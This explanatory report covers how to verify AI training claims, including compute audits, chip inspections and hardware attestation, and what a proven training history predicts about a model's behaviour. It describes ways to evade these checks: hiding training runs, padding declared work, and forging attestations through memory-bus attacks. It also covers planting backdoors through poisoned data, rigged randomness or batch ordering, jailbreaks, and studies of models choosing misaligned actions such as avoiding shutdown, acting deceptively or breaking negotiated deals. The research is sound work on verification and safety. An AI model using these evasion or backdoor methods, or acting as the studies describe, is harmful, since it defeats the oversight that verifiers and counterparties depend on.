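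*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into four checks: that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no secret data centres. A cheat will target the weakest check, so a strong proof of the declared run adds little if nobody is looking for hidden chips.

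To look for undeclared work in a known data centre, a verifier can count the hours for which the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters, and subtract the hours that the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour · utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it ranges from below 1% to about 90%. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can do about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour at peak speed. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, the 7-billion-weight run accounts for 58,300 chip-hours. But a developer who reached 50% needed only 46,700, and could have used the other 11,700 for a secret run of 2.1 × 10^22 operations, a quarter the size of the declared one. If the verifier assumes 50%, an honest developer who reached only 40% can't account for 11,700 hours. Baker and colleagues suggest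 giving developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is difficult because power use also depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the cooling. Trainers also often recalculate some intermediate values to save memory, so the chip does more operations than the formula counts. Alternatively, the verifier could compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, although a developer might find a way to run the job in less time and keep the same pattern.

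A developer hiding a run has a reason to exaggerate its declared work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do so. The developer could claim to have run the same job several times, add useless calculations to the declared code and then skip them, or claim that a model generated text that the developer could predict without running the model. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to detect. Proof-of-learning can help set an upper limit on the compute used by a hidden run. If the verifier knows the total capacity of the chips and has a sound minimum for each declared job, subtracting those minimums from the capacity gives the most that a hidden run could have used.

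Baker and colleagues also consider devices that record traffic between servers, but at 100 gigabytes per second such a device would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Secret data centres require other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory onward, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical methods will probably remain possible to evade until much more research is done.

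### Inspecting a sample of chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to find hidden training runs without measuring everything a data centre does. Each chip keeps occasional traces of its work, and the developer has to explain the traces on a random sample of chips:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the network's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it where only the built-in software can write.
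2. The developer keeps a training record for every run, large or small, and reports hashes of these records to the verifier.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that leads to those weights. An isolated group of computers that both sides trust replays parts of the record, so the inspectors never see the data or the weights.
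5. If the record holds up, the verifier uses it to check whether the run broke any rules.

The snapshots have to come at random times, or the developer could load harmless weights just before each one. Every run must also start from a known random seed, so that the developer can't report one long run as several short ones.

The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the developer owns C chips that can each do a operations per day. A hidden run of H operations spread over T days needs at least H / (aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part in it with a probability of H / (aTC). The chip must also have taken a snapshot. If it takes f snapshots per day on average, the chance that it took at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f · T_m). The chance that one inspection finds evidence of the run is therefore

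q = H / (aTC) · (1 − e^(−f · T_m))

All n inspections miss with a probability of (1 − q)^n. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

inspections, spread over the T days. Take a developer with 100,000 H100s and a hidden run of 10^25 operations that lasts a year. At 8.64 × 10^19 operations per chip per day, the run needs about 317 chips, or 0.32% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days and monitoring periods of 30 days, 95% of those chips hold a snapshot, so q is 0.30%. A 90% chance of catching the run takes about 760 inspections a year.

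With these settings, n is about 2.4 times the number of such runs that all the chips together could complete in a year. Small runs are therefore very hard to find. To catch a hidden run of 8.4 × 10^22 operations among the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 91,000 inspections a year, nearly one for every chip. Shavit gives these annual figures for larger runs:

| Size of the hidden run | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
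|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 (projected model) | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The calculation slightly overstates what inspections can achieve. A snapshot from the first H operations of a run doesn't show that the run went over the limit, so the guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. To catch runs of 10^25 operations, the verifier must set H to half that and carry out about 1,530 inspections.

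A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run. Shavit handles this by treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The figure of 10 million chips is probably out of date. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in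 2023, and the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity.

The scheme also has problems that more inspectors can't solve. Chips already on the market may lack the necessary security features. Data centres also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to specify which jobs a chip should log. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

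The scheme also works only if the developer can't invent a training record that explains an incriminating snapshot, and the known tests, including those of Choi and colleagues, don't provably prevent this. Random snapshots make forgery harder if the developer has to commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't know which weights a chip will record. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

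### What a processor can sign

Shavit's snapshots are useful only if the owner of a chip can't reprogram it to log something else. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this kind of tampering. They are parts of a processor where a program can run without interference from the machine's other software, including the operating system. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program is running there.

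Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use Intel's version, called SGX. An SGX attestation contains:

- a hash of the program as first loaded into protected memory;
- a hash of the public key of whoever signed the program;
- a short piece of data that the program chooses, such as a hash of its result;
- version information, and whether the program is running in debug mode.

A key inside the processor signs all this, and Intel certifies the key. The verifier checks the signature and Intel's certificate, then compares the program's hash with the hash of code it has read. If the hashes match, and the program signs a result only after calculating it, the verifier can conclude that the calculation took place.

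Someone still has to read the program, because code with a bug or a backdoor also has a valid hash. Duddu and colleagues run ordinary Python programs in SGX with a tool called Gramine, which has two lists of files. Files on the "trusted" list have their hashes built into the program's identity, so the owner can't replace them. Files on the "allowed" list have no such protection, so the verifier also has to check that the training script isn't on that list.

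*Laminator* uses these attestations to support developers' claims about their models. One attestation can link a model's hash to the architecture and dataset used to train it and to the training configuration, including the objective and learning rate. Others can cover the proportions of different groups in the training data, the model's accuracy on a test set, or which model and input produced a particular output.

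The verifier links the statements by their hashes. For example, a hospital association might sign the hash of a dataset to confirm where the records came from. One attestation then shows that a model was trained on the dataset with that hash, and another shows that this model reached 91% accuracy. In Duddu and colleagues' design, the verifier therefore trusts the chip maker for the calculations and outside certifiers for facts about the world.

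Attestation is much more flexible than a zero-knowledge proof because it works with any ordinary program. Duddu and colleagues expect it to add very little overhead if the developer already trains in a protected environment. According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and others have built or announced similar protection for AI chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of it in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

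For compute, an attestation has the same limitation as a training record. It shows that one run happened, but the owner can leave out attestations from other runs or train elsewhere. Setting an upper limit on the compute used would require chips that log every job and don't let the owner turn logging off. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which a chip starts only with approved software, which signs a certificate for each job and makes missing certificates noticeable. A chip could also slow itself down unless it regularly received confirmation that the verifier had seen its certificates. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could abuse monitoring hardware to conduct unreasonable surveillance of people doing legitimate work.

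### When the prover owns the machine

*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) observes that most security models for trusted execution environments left out physical attacks because they took too much skill and money. Researchers have since shown that this assumption is unsafe. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with access to a server attaches a device to its memory and extracts secrets from the protected part. Both attacks exploit the fact that current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Fixing this requires changes to the processor, not just a software update.

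Some of the stolen secrets are attestation keys. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can recover the complete certification key on one of Intel's current systems. An owner with such a key could sign an attestation for a training run that never took place, and a verifier would see a valid signature from a genuine processor.

Attestation was mainly meant to protect a customer's program from others who use or run the machine. In a proof of training, the developer who might cheat owns the machine and has unlimited time alone with it. *TEE Anchor* points out that these physical attacks require access to the machine, so an attestation is more convincing if the developer rents its machines from a well-guarded data centre. The verifier then has to trust the data centre's staff. That is often reasonable when the developer is a small company renting a few servers, but developers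 of the largest models may own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do.

Keeping the developer out of the building may not be enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret underlying attestation from one generation of AMD server processors.

These attacks also weaken Shavit's inspections. Shavit accepted that an owner with enough time could defeat a chip's protections, but expected most attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. However, the owner could probably remove a device plugged into the memory slots before the inspection. The published attacks are on server processors rather than AI chips, but Shavit suggested letting the server processor do the logging if the AI chip can't, and the attacks would then apply.

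Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protection technologies. They conclude that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand attack by a determined state. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Trusting a chip maker, a replay or a proof

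Attestation requires trust in the company that designs the chip and certifies its keys. This is a small thing to ask in an ordinary commercial contract, since Intel or NVIDIA has little to gain from helping a customer cheat. It is much more to ask of rival states, because either could pressure its own chip makers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs, and estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install.

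Checking a proof by replaying training steps doesn't require trusting the prover's hardware, but it can require trusting other parties. In Su and colleagues' protocol, for example, the verifier has to trust the committee that replays the steps and whoever set its error limits. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither kind of trust, but it isn't yet practical for large models.

The methods also fail in different ways. A random replay may miss a false step, but the verifier can estimate how likely that is and run more checks. If someone finds a better test later, the verifier can apply it to the old record, provided the prover has kept the checkpoints. If an attestation key is stolen, every statement signed with it becomes suspect, and nobody can tell the true ones from the false ones without other evidence. The checking program in Training Witnesses has the same weakness.

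Su and colleagues call hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary", which seems fair. A client who rents machines from an established data centre for a small fine-tuning job can probably rely on it. If the developer owns the machines and has millions of dollars at stake, the verifier should also require the developer to commit to its checkpoints, and then replay a random selection of them. To enforce a limit on total compute, the verifier would still have to look for undeclared chips.

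## What a proven training history says about behaviour

Suppose the proof has worked, and the verifier knows for certain which data, objective and compute produced a set of weights. The supplier who deals with the manufacturer's purchasing agent still doesn't know whether it will honour a price once a cheaper offer arrives. The training history can only change the odds. If X is the behaviour in question, D the data and O the objective, then

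odds of X given D and O = earlier odds of X · P(D, O | X) / P(D, O | not X)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The fraction on the right compares how common this training history is among agents that do X with how common it is among agents that don't. If the fraction is 1, even a perfect proof gives the supplier no information about X. The proof makes D and O certain, but the fraction has to come from experience with other models.

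### Forecasting conduct from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well forecasters can make this inference before training starts. Their benchmark covers 17 language models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster sees the dataset and estimates the probability that fine-tuning on it will worsen a given failure mode in a given model. To check the forecasts, they asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after fine-tuning. They counted a model as worse only if the rise in failures was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes. In the final test, where the models and datasets were new to the forecaster, 22% of the cases got worse.

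Leading language models did little better than guessing when asked directly. A more elaborate forecaster did better. An AI agent searches the dataset for corrupting patterns, another model scores how strongly they push toward the failure, and a simple formula combines the scores with how common that failure is in general and how often the model already showed it. The forecaster rated a case that got worse as riskier than one that didn't 80% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it was right in 69.7% of cases.

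If the method is right equally often on both kinds of case, a warning multiplies the odds by 0.697/0.303, or 2.3. That raises a probability of 22% to 39%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 11%. This is useful information, but too weak to justify signing a large contract on its own. The benchmark also leaves out reinforcement learning, and multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for behaviour. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually gave better multiple-choice answers, but an audit of open-ended conversations found little improvement.

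Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, also affects conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. For some of the scenarios they had written matching training documents, and for others they had not:

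| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

In the matching scenarios, the documents about well-behaved AI cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight. All four models then went through the same further training in safety and helpfulness. After that, with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that asked for good conduct, the model trained on the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text, so its odds were still lower by a factor of about five.

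The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse at first, but after the further training it behaved better than the ordinary model. Anyone who judged it by its pretraining data alone would have expected it to end up worse. The error bars in this experiment reflect variation across eight ways of putting the questions, not across repeated training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

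Research on persona vectors suggests one reason early training has lasting effects. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text, and a persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining, and that vectors taken from early checkpoints still steer the finished model. Later training seems to adjust how strongly a trait shows rather than create it again. This gives a verifier another reason to ask for the record of the starting weights.

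### Predicting one situation from another

A supplier may be able to test an agent in one kind of situation and want to know about another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the training history can help with this. They fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They also did this for sycophancy. The two rates followed

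Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice elsewhere 54% of the time, and one at 50% would do so 31% of the time.

For each pair of subjects, all five models lay close to one line, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along it. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs shown together. It did less well when Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on a model they had left out of the fit, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. Training only the last few layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice, so less of the habit carried over to other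 subjects.

The supplier would thus need both a proven record of the data and the layers trained, to choose which line to use, and a test on the trained subject, to find where on the line the agent lies. Someone must also have already fitted the line on other models with the same data, and nobody has done so for negotiating agents.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Two honest runs with the same data and objective can produce agents that act differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in an early study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. On questions that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor",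 scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same pattern in a speech recognizer. Six runs that started from identical weights and differed only in their seed had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on the kind of recordings they had trained on. On recordings from a different source, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the new ones. Larger and more varied training sets reduced the differences between runs but didn't remove them.

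The largest of these comparisons concerns jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took base models with a billion parameters from 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining runs per mixture. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, in different data orders, which made 150 models. For each of about 3,200 prompts they measured how often a model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between pairs of models:

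| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate runs (one mixture only) | 0.844 |
| The same data | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Sharing the data raised the correlation by only 0.03, and sharing the run raised it by a further 0.17. Repeating a run from the same seed barely raised it because of rounding differences, so a fixed seed doesn't determine behaviour unless the arithmetic is also exact.

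The data mattered much more for how often a model gave in overall. The choice of data mixture explained 49% of the differences in this overall rate, with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). If this carries over to bargaining, a supplier who knows an agent's training data might be able to estimate how often it breaks its word, but could hardly predict when it will do so.

The problem may be smaller for large models than these results suggest. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Predictions became more similar again late in training for larger models, but never did for smaller ones. Still, the BERT runs showed that models with similar predictions on ordinary text can behave differently in unusual situations. Until someone repeats the jailbreak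 comparison on large models, a client should test the weights it will deal with, not another model trained on the same data.

### Data that look harmless

Reading all the training data may not be enough to predict a trait either. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

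1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student questions such as which animal it liked best.

In one test, an untrained student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4%, although the numbers contained no visible reference to wolves.

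But the effect is fragile. It occurred when Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and its strength depended on the size of the added matrices. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It is therefore worth proving the training method as well as the data. The origin of the data is also worth proving, because a verifier who knows that the numbers came from a model with a preference for wolves has a reason to test the student for that preference.

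Some forecasting methods can pick up such hidden signals. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), searches for suspicious words or meanings predicted no change in a model that was about to acquire a preference for pandas. The paper's own method predicted the right direction but badly underestimated the size of the change, giving a rate of 23.2% when the actual rate after training was 63.4%. For one model, the method took about a tenth of the GPU time of the fine-tuning.

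Even data without any such signal can change a trait. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models' preferences for certain animals rose and fell irregularly during training on output from a teacher with no assigned preference. The preferences that were common at the start changed the most. A small change in behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what the data contained.

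### Narrow training with broad effects

Even when the flaw in the data is visible, its effects can be surprisingly wide. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages, including "I am bored", an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, added a test using chemistry answers from a public forum, with the highest-rated human answer to each question in one dataset and the lowest-rated in another. Training on the lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. One possible explanation is that any further training undoes part of the earlier safety training. A developer could therefore prove that it fine-tuned a model only on the best human answers and still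 make the model seem safer than it is.

The damage is partly predictable. The model's activations on test questions before any fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores between questions. Mukherjee's lines also describe emergent misalignment. So these findings weigh more against a naive reading of the training data, in which a model trained on bad code merely writes bad code, than against forecasting in general.

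Poisoning is harder to forecast because a very small amount of data can cause it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this didn't weaken the effect.

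A proof that 99.99% of the data came from approved sources would therefore leave ample room for a backdoor. Reading a sample wouldn't help much. If the 260 billion tokens of the largest run came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Souly and colleagues also note that ordinary tests can miss such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger phrase. Gibberish is a crude kind of misbehaviour, but in fine-tuning experiments they found that whether a model learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

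### Randomness chosen in bad faith

A dishonest trainer may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without changing the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a provider to train a model for approving loans. The provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the algorithm's random numbers with numbers that only look random. Anyone with a secret key can then change any application slightly so that the model approves it. Goldwasser's team prove, under common cryptographic assumptions, that nobody can feasibly tell this model from an honest one, even with access to the weights and the training data.

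The proof shows that a model can contain a hidden backdoor even when the record of its data and algorithm is true. It covers only two simple types of model, with at most one hidden layer, and doesn't show that anyone can plant such a backdoor in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies: the client supplies the randomness, the provider proves that it drew the random numbers honestly, or several parties generate them together. They warn that these work only if the provider just supplies computing power. A provider that also designs the training method, as most developers do, has other choices it could abuse.

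An attacker can also exploit the order of the data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed on small image and text classifiers that someone who controls only the order and selection of batches can ruin a model's accuracy or plant a backdoor, even though every example is genuine and correctly labelled. The attack works because training relies on batches being random samples, and hardly anyone checks that they are.

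A seed that both sides draw after the prover has committed to the data, as described earlier, takes away these choices. It does little about the other problems in this section, and access to the data solves only some of them:

| Problem | Jointly drawn seed | Full access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer picks the starting weights or data order | Solves it if the verifier checks that the run used the seed | Doesn't help, since the data are genuine |
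| Honest runs on the same data act differently | Removes the trainer's choice between seeds, but not the differences | Doesn't help |
| Data carry a trait of the model that wrote them | Doesn't help | Reading rarely reveals it; knowing which model wrote the data does help |
| Narrow flaws have broad effects | Doesn't help | Helps a forecaster, but leaves much uncertainty |
| A few hundred poisoned documents | Doesn't help | Helps only if a search of all the data finds them |

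Full access also helps after something has gone wrong. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released all the data they used to adapt it. The paper often traces the model's unintended habits to simple causes, such as an accidental correlation in one dataset or a narrow set of examples used to represent a broad idea. A client who holds only a hash of the data can't trace habits back to the data in this way.

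### Proven weights and the agent at the table

All the proofs in the earlier sections are about weights. The agent that negotiates also has a system prompt, tools, a memory of earlier dealings and perhaps a recent update. The identity gap is the difference between the weights the verifier checked and the agent it deals with.

A prompt alone can greatly change how a model behaves. Nief's team trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, while the student's system prompt identified it as ChatGPT. With that prompt, the trained student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With the same weights, the figure was 13.0% when the prompt was empty and 0.9% when the prompt identified the student as Qwen, another company's model. This is an extreme case that depends on an unusual way of training, but it shows that a complete and correct proof of the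 weights can be consistent with a behaviour appearing in anywhere from 1% to 98% of answers.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and memory, which don't appear in the training record. A purchasing agent with a tool for cancelling orders can use it to break a promise. An agent with notes of two late deliveries by a supplier may treat that supplier differently than the agent that passed the tests would.

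Updates are in principle the easiest part of the gap to close, because any change to the weights changes their hash. But the supplier sees only messages and can't tell which weights produced them. An attestation can link an output to the model and input that produced it, and if the input includes the prompt, the stored notes and the replies from tools, the attestation covers most of the agent. The manufacturer may not want to reveal a prompt that contains its highest acceptable price, but it could show a hash of the prompt, or prove that the prompt contains a clause both sides have agreed on.

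Without such evidence, the supplier could try to recognise the model by its behaviour. In their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues matched a model to the right one of 75 pretraining runs 98% of the time, using only its pattern of refusals on 50 random prompts. Because the models they matched had received separate safety training, a match shows a common origin but can't show that nobody has updated the model since.

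### Testing the agent directly

Testing the agent directly avoids most of this reasoning. The tester puts the whole agent, with its prompt and tools, into many situations and counts how often it misbehaves. As with spot checks of a training record, rare failures are easy to miss. An agent that breaks its word in one deal out of a thousand has a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. Passing them all therefore makes a failure rate above 0.1% unlikely, but still allows for about ten broken promises over 10,000 deals.

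The calculation assumes that the test situations resemble the real ones. The 100 copies of BERT were indistinguishable on the ordinary test but performed very differently on another. The calculation also assumes that nobody is deliberately triggering the agent's rare failures. If the agent misbehaves only after a secret phrase, no realistic number of ordinary tests will reveal this, and anyone who knows the phrase can use it in the deal where they gain most from it.

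A training history can provide evidence about behaviour that tests can't. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 22% chance that the agent has a habit of dropping deals in 1% of situations. A favourable forecast from the training data, as accurate as the one by Chen's team, lowers this to 11%. A clean run of 300 tests lowers it from 22% to 1.4%, and the two together lower it to 0.6% if their errors are independent. For an ordinary habit like this one, nearly all of the reduction comes from the tests. But if the habit depends on a secret phrase, the 300 tests leave the estimate at 22%. Only evidence about the weights or their training could lower it, such as an exact replay from a jointly drawn seed together with a thorough search of the data.

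## Using proven training facts in bargaining between AI agents

Evidence about an agent is useful in a negotiation only if it changes what someone offers or accepts. A buyer who learns from a training record that the seller's agent is slightly more likely to hold out for a good price may still make the same offer. The value of a proven training fact therefore depends on what each side stands to lose if the talks fail.

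### Why talks fail when a deal exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments ever fight, since both would be better off agreeing to the likely result and saving the cost of the war. In his example, two sides can divide $100 or fight, at a cost of $20 each, for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 · 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B.

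If each side is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war and no split can satisfy both. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this requires private information. They could settle it by telling each other what they know, but Fearon argues that they don't because each side also wants a better deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight.

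In his model, A demands a share and B either accepts or fights. If A knows how much B would lose by fighting, it demands the most B will accept, and there is no war. If A doesn't know, a larger demand gets it more if B accepts but makes war more likely. Unless A would itself lose too much by fighting, its best demand usually carries some risk of war. Letting B announce its intentions first doesn't help, because B would make any announcement that lowered A's demand, however determined it was, so A would learn nothing from it. A signal is informative only if sending it involves a loss that a less determined B might not accept.

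The crisis of July 1914 is one of his cases. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. The same uncertainty can lead to a settlement or a war, so such a theory can give the odds of war but can't predict which cases will end in it.

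Fearon's other main explanation for war is that two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even when neither has hidden information. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. Attacking first raises either side's chance of winning it all from 50% to 70%, but A loses 20 by fighting and B loses 10. A then needs at least 70 − 20 = 50 not to attack, and B needs 70 − 10 = 60. That adds up to 110, so any split leaves at least one side with a reason to attack. A proof about B's past can't remove B's reason to attack, even if it corrects A's beliefs about B.

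### Which facts a training record can prove

Fearon wrote about governments, and applying his model to training records is an inference. It helps to start by sorting the things that A would like to know about B's agent:

| What A wants to know | Kind of fact | What a training record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which objective the training rewarded | Provenance | Proof, if it covers every stage of training |
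| Whether both agents descend from the same weights | Provenance | Proof |
| Whether the training left something out, such as A's past negotiations | Provenance | Proof, if it covers every step and the starting weights |
| The least offer the agent will accept | Behavioural | A change in the odds |
| Whether the agent will carry out a threat | Behavioural | A change in the odds |
| Whether the agent will keep the deal | Behavioural | A change in the odds |
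| What a failed negotiation would cost the agent's owner | Neither | Nothing directly |

The last row is the private information in Fearon's model. A government's cost of war determines the least it will accept. The least an AI agent will accept also depends on its training and its prompt, so it may refuse an offer that its owner would gladly have taken, or accept one that its owner would have refused.

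### An example with numbers

Suppose A offers B a share of 100, and B can accept it or start a conflict. As in Fearon's example, a conflict gives each side 50 minus its own losses. A loses 20, a tough B loses 10 and a soft B loses 40, so a conflict leaves them with 30, 40 and 10 respectively. B accepts any offer at least as good as conflict. A can't tell which kind of B it faces, but knows that 60% are soft. All these numbers are invented, as are the figures below for the share of agents that hold a record.

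Only two offers make sense. A soft B accepts 10, a tough B accepts 40, and anything in between just gives a soft B more than it needs. If A offers 40, everyone accepts and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 from a soft B and gets 30 from a conflict with a tough one:

0.6 · 90 + 0.4 · 30 = 66

A therefore offers 10, and a conflict follows 40% of the time. Each conflict destroys 20 for A and 10 for B, even though a deal at 40 would have left both at least as well off.

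Now suppose B can show a training record, such as proof of a certain objective, that 90% of tough agents and 30% of soft ones hold. Out of 100 agents, 36 tough and 18 soft ones have the record, so a holder is tough with probability 2/3. If A offers a holder 10, it expects (1/3) · 90 + (2/3) · 30 = 50, which is less than the 60 it keeps by offering 40. A therefore offers 40 to holders and 10 to everyone else. The only conflicts left are with the 4 tough agents in 100 that have no record.

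If 70% of soft agents hold the record, the holders are 36 tough and 42 soft agents. A gets about 62 by offering them 10, which is still more than 60, so A makes every B the same offer as before and the record has no effect.

| | Conflict | A's average | Tough B's average | Soft B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 40% | 66 | 40 | 10 |
| Record held by 90% of tough and 30% of soft agents | 4% | 71.4 | 40 | 19 |
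| Record held by 90% of tough and 70% of soft agents | 40% | 66 | 40 | 10 |
| A knows B's type for certain | 0% | 78 | 40 | 10 |

The bottom row shows what A could achieve with a reliable test of the lowest offer B would accept. A would prefer that test to the record, but a soft B that holds the record would prefer the record, because it gets 40 with the record and would get 10 with the test.

### How strong the evidence has to be

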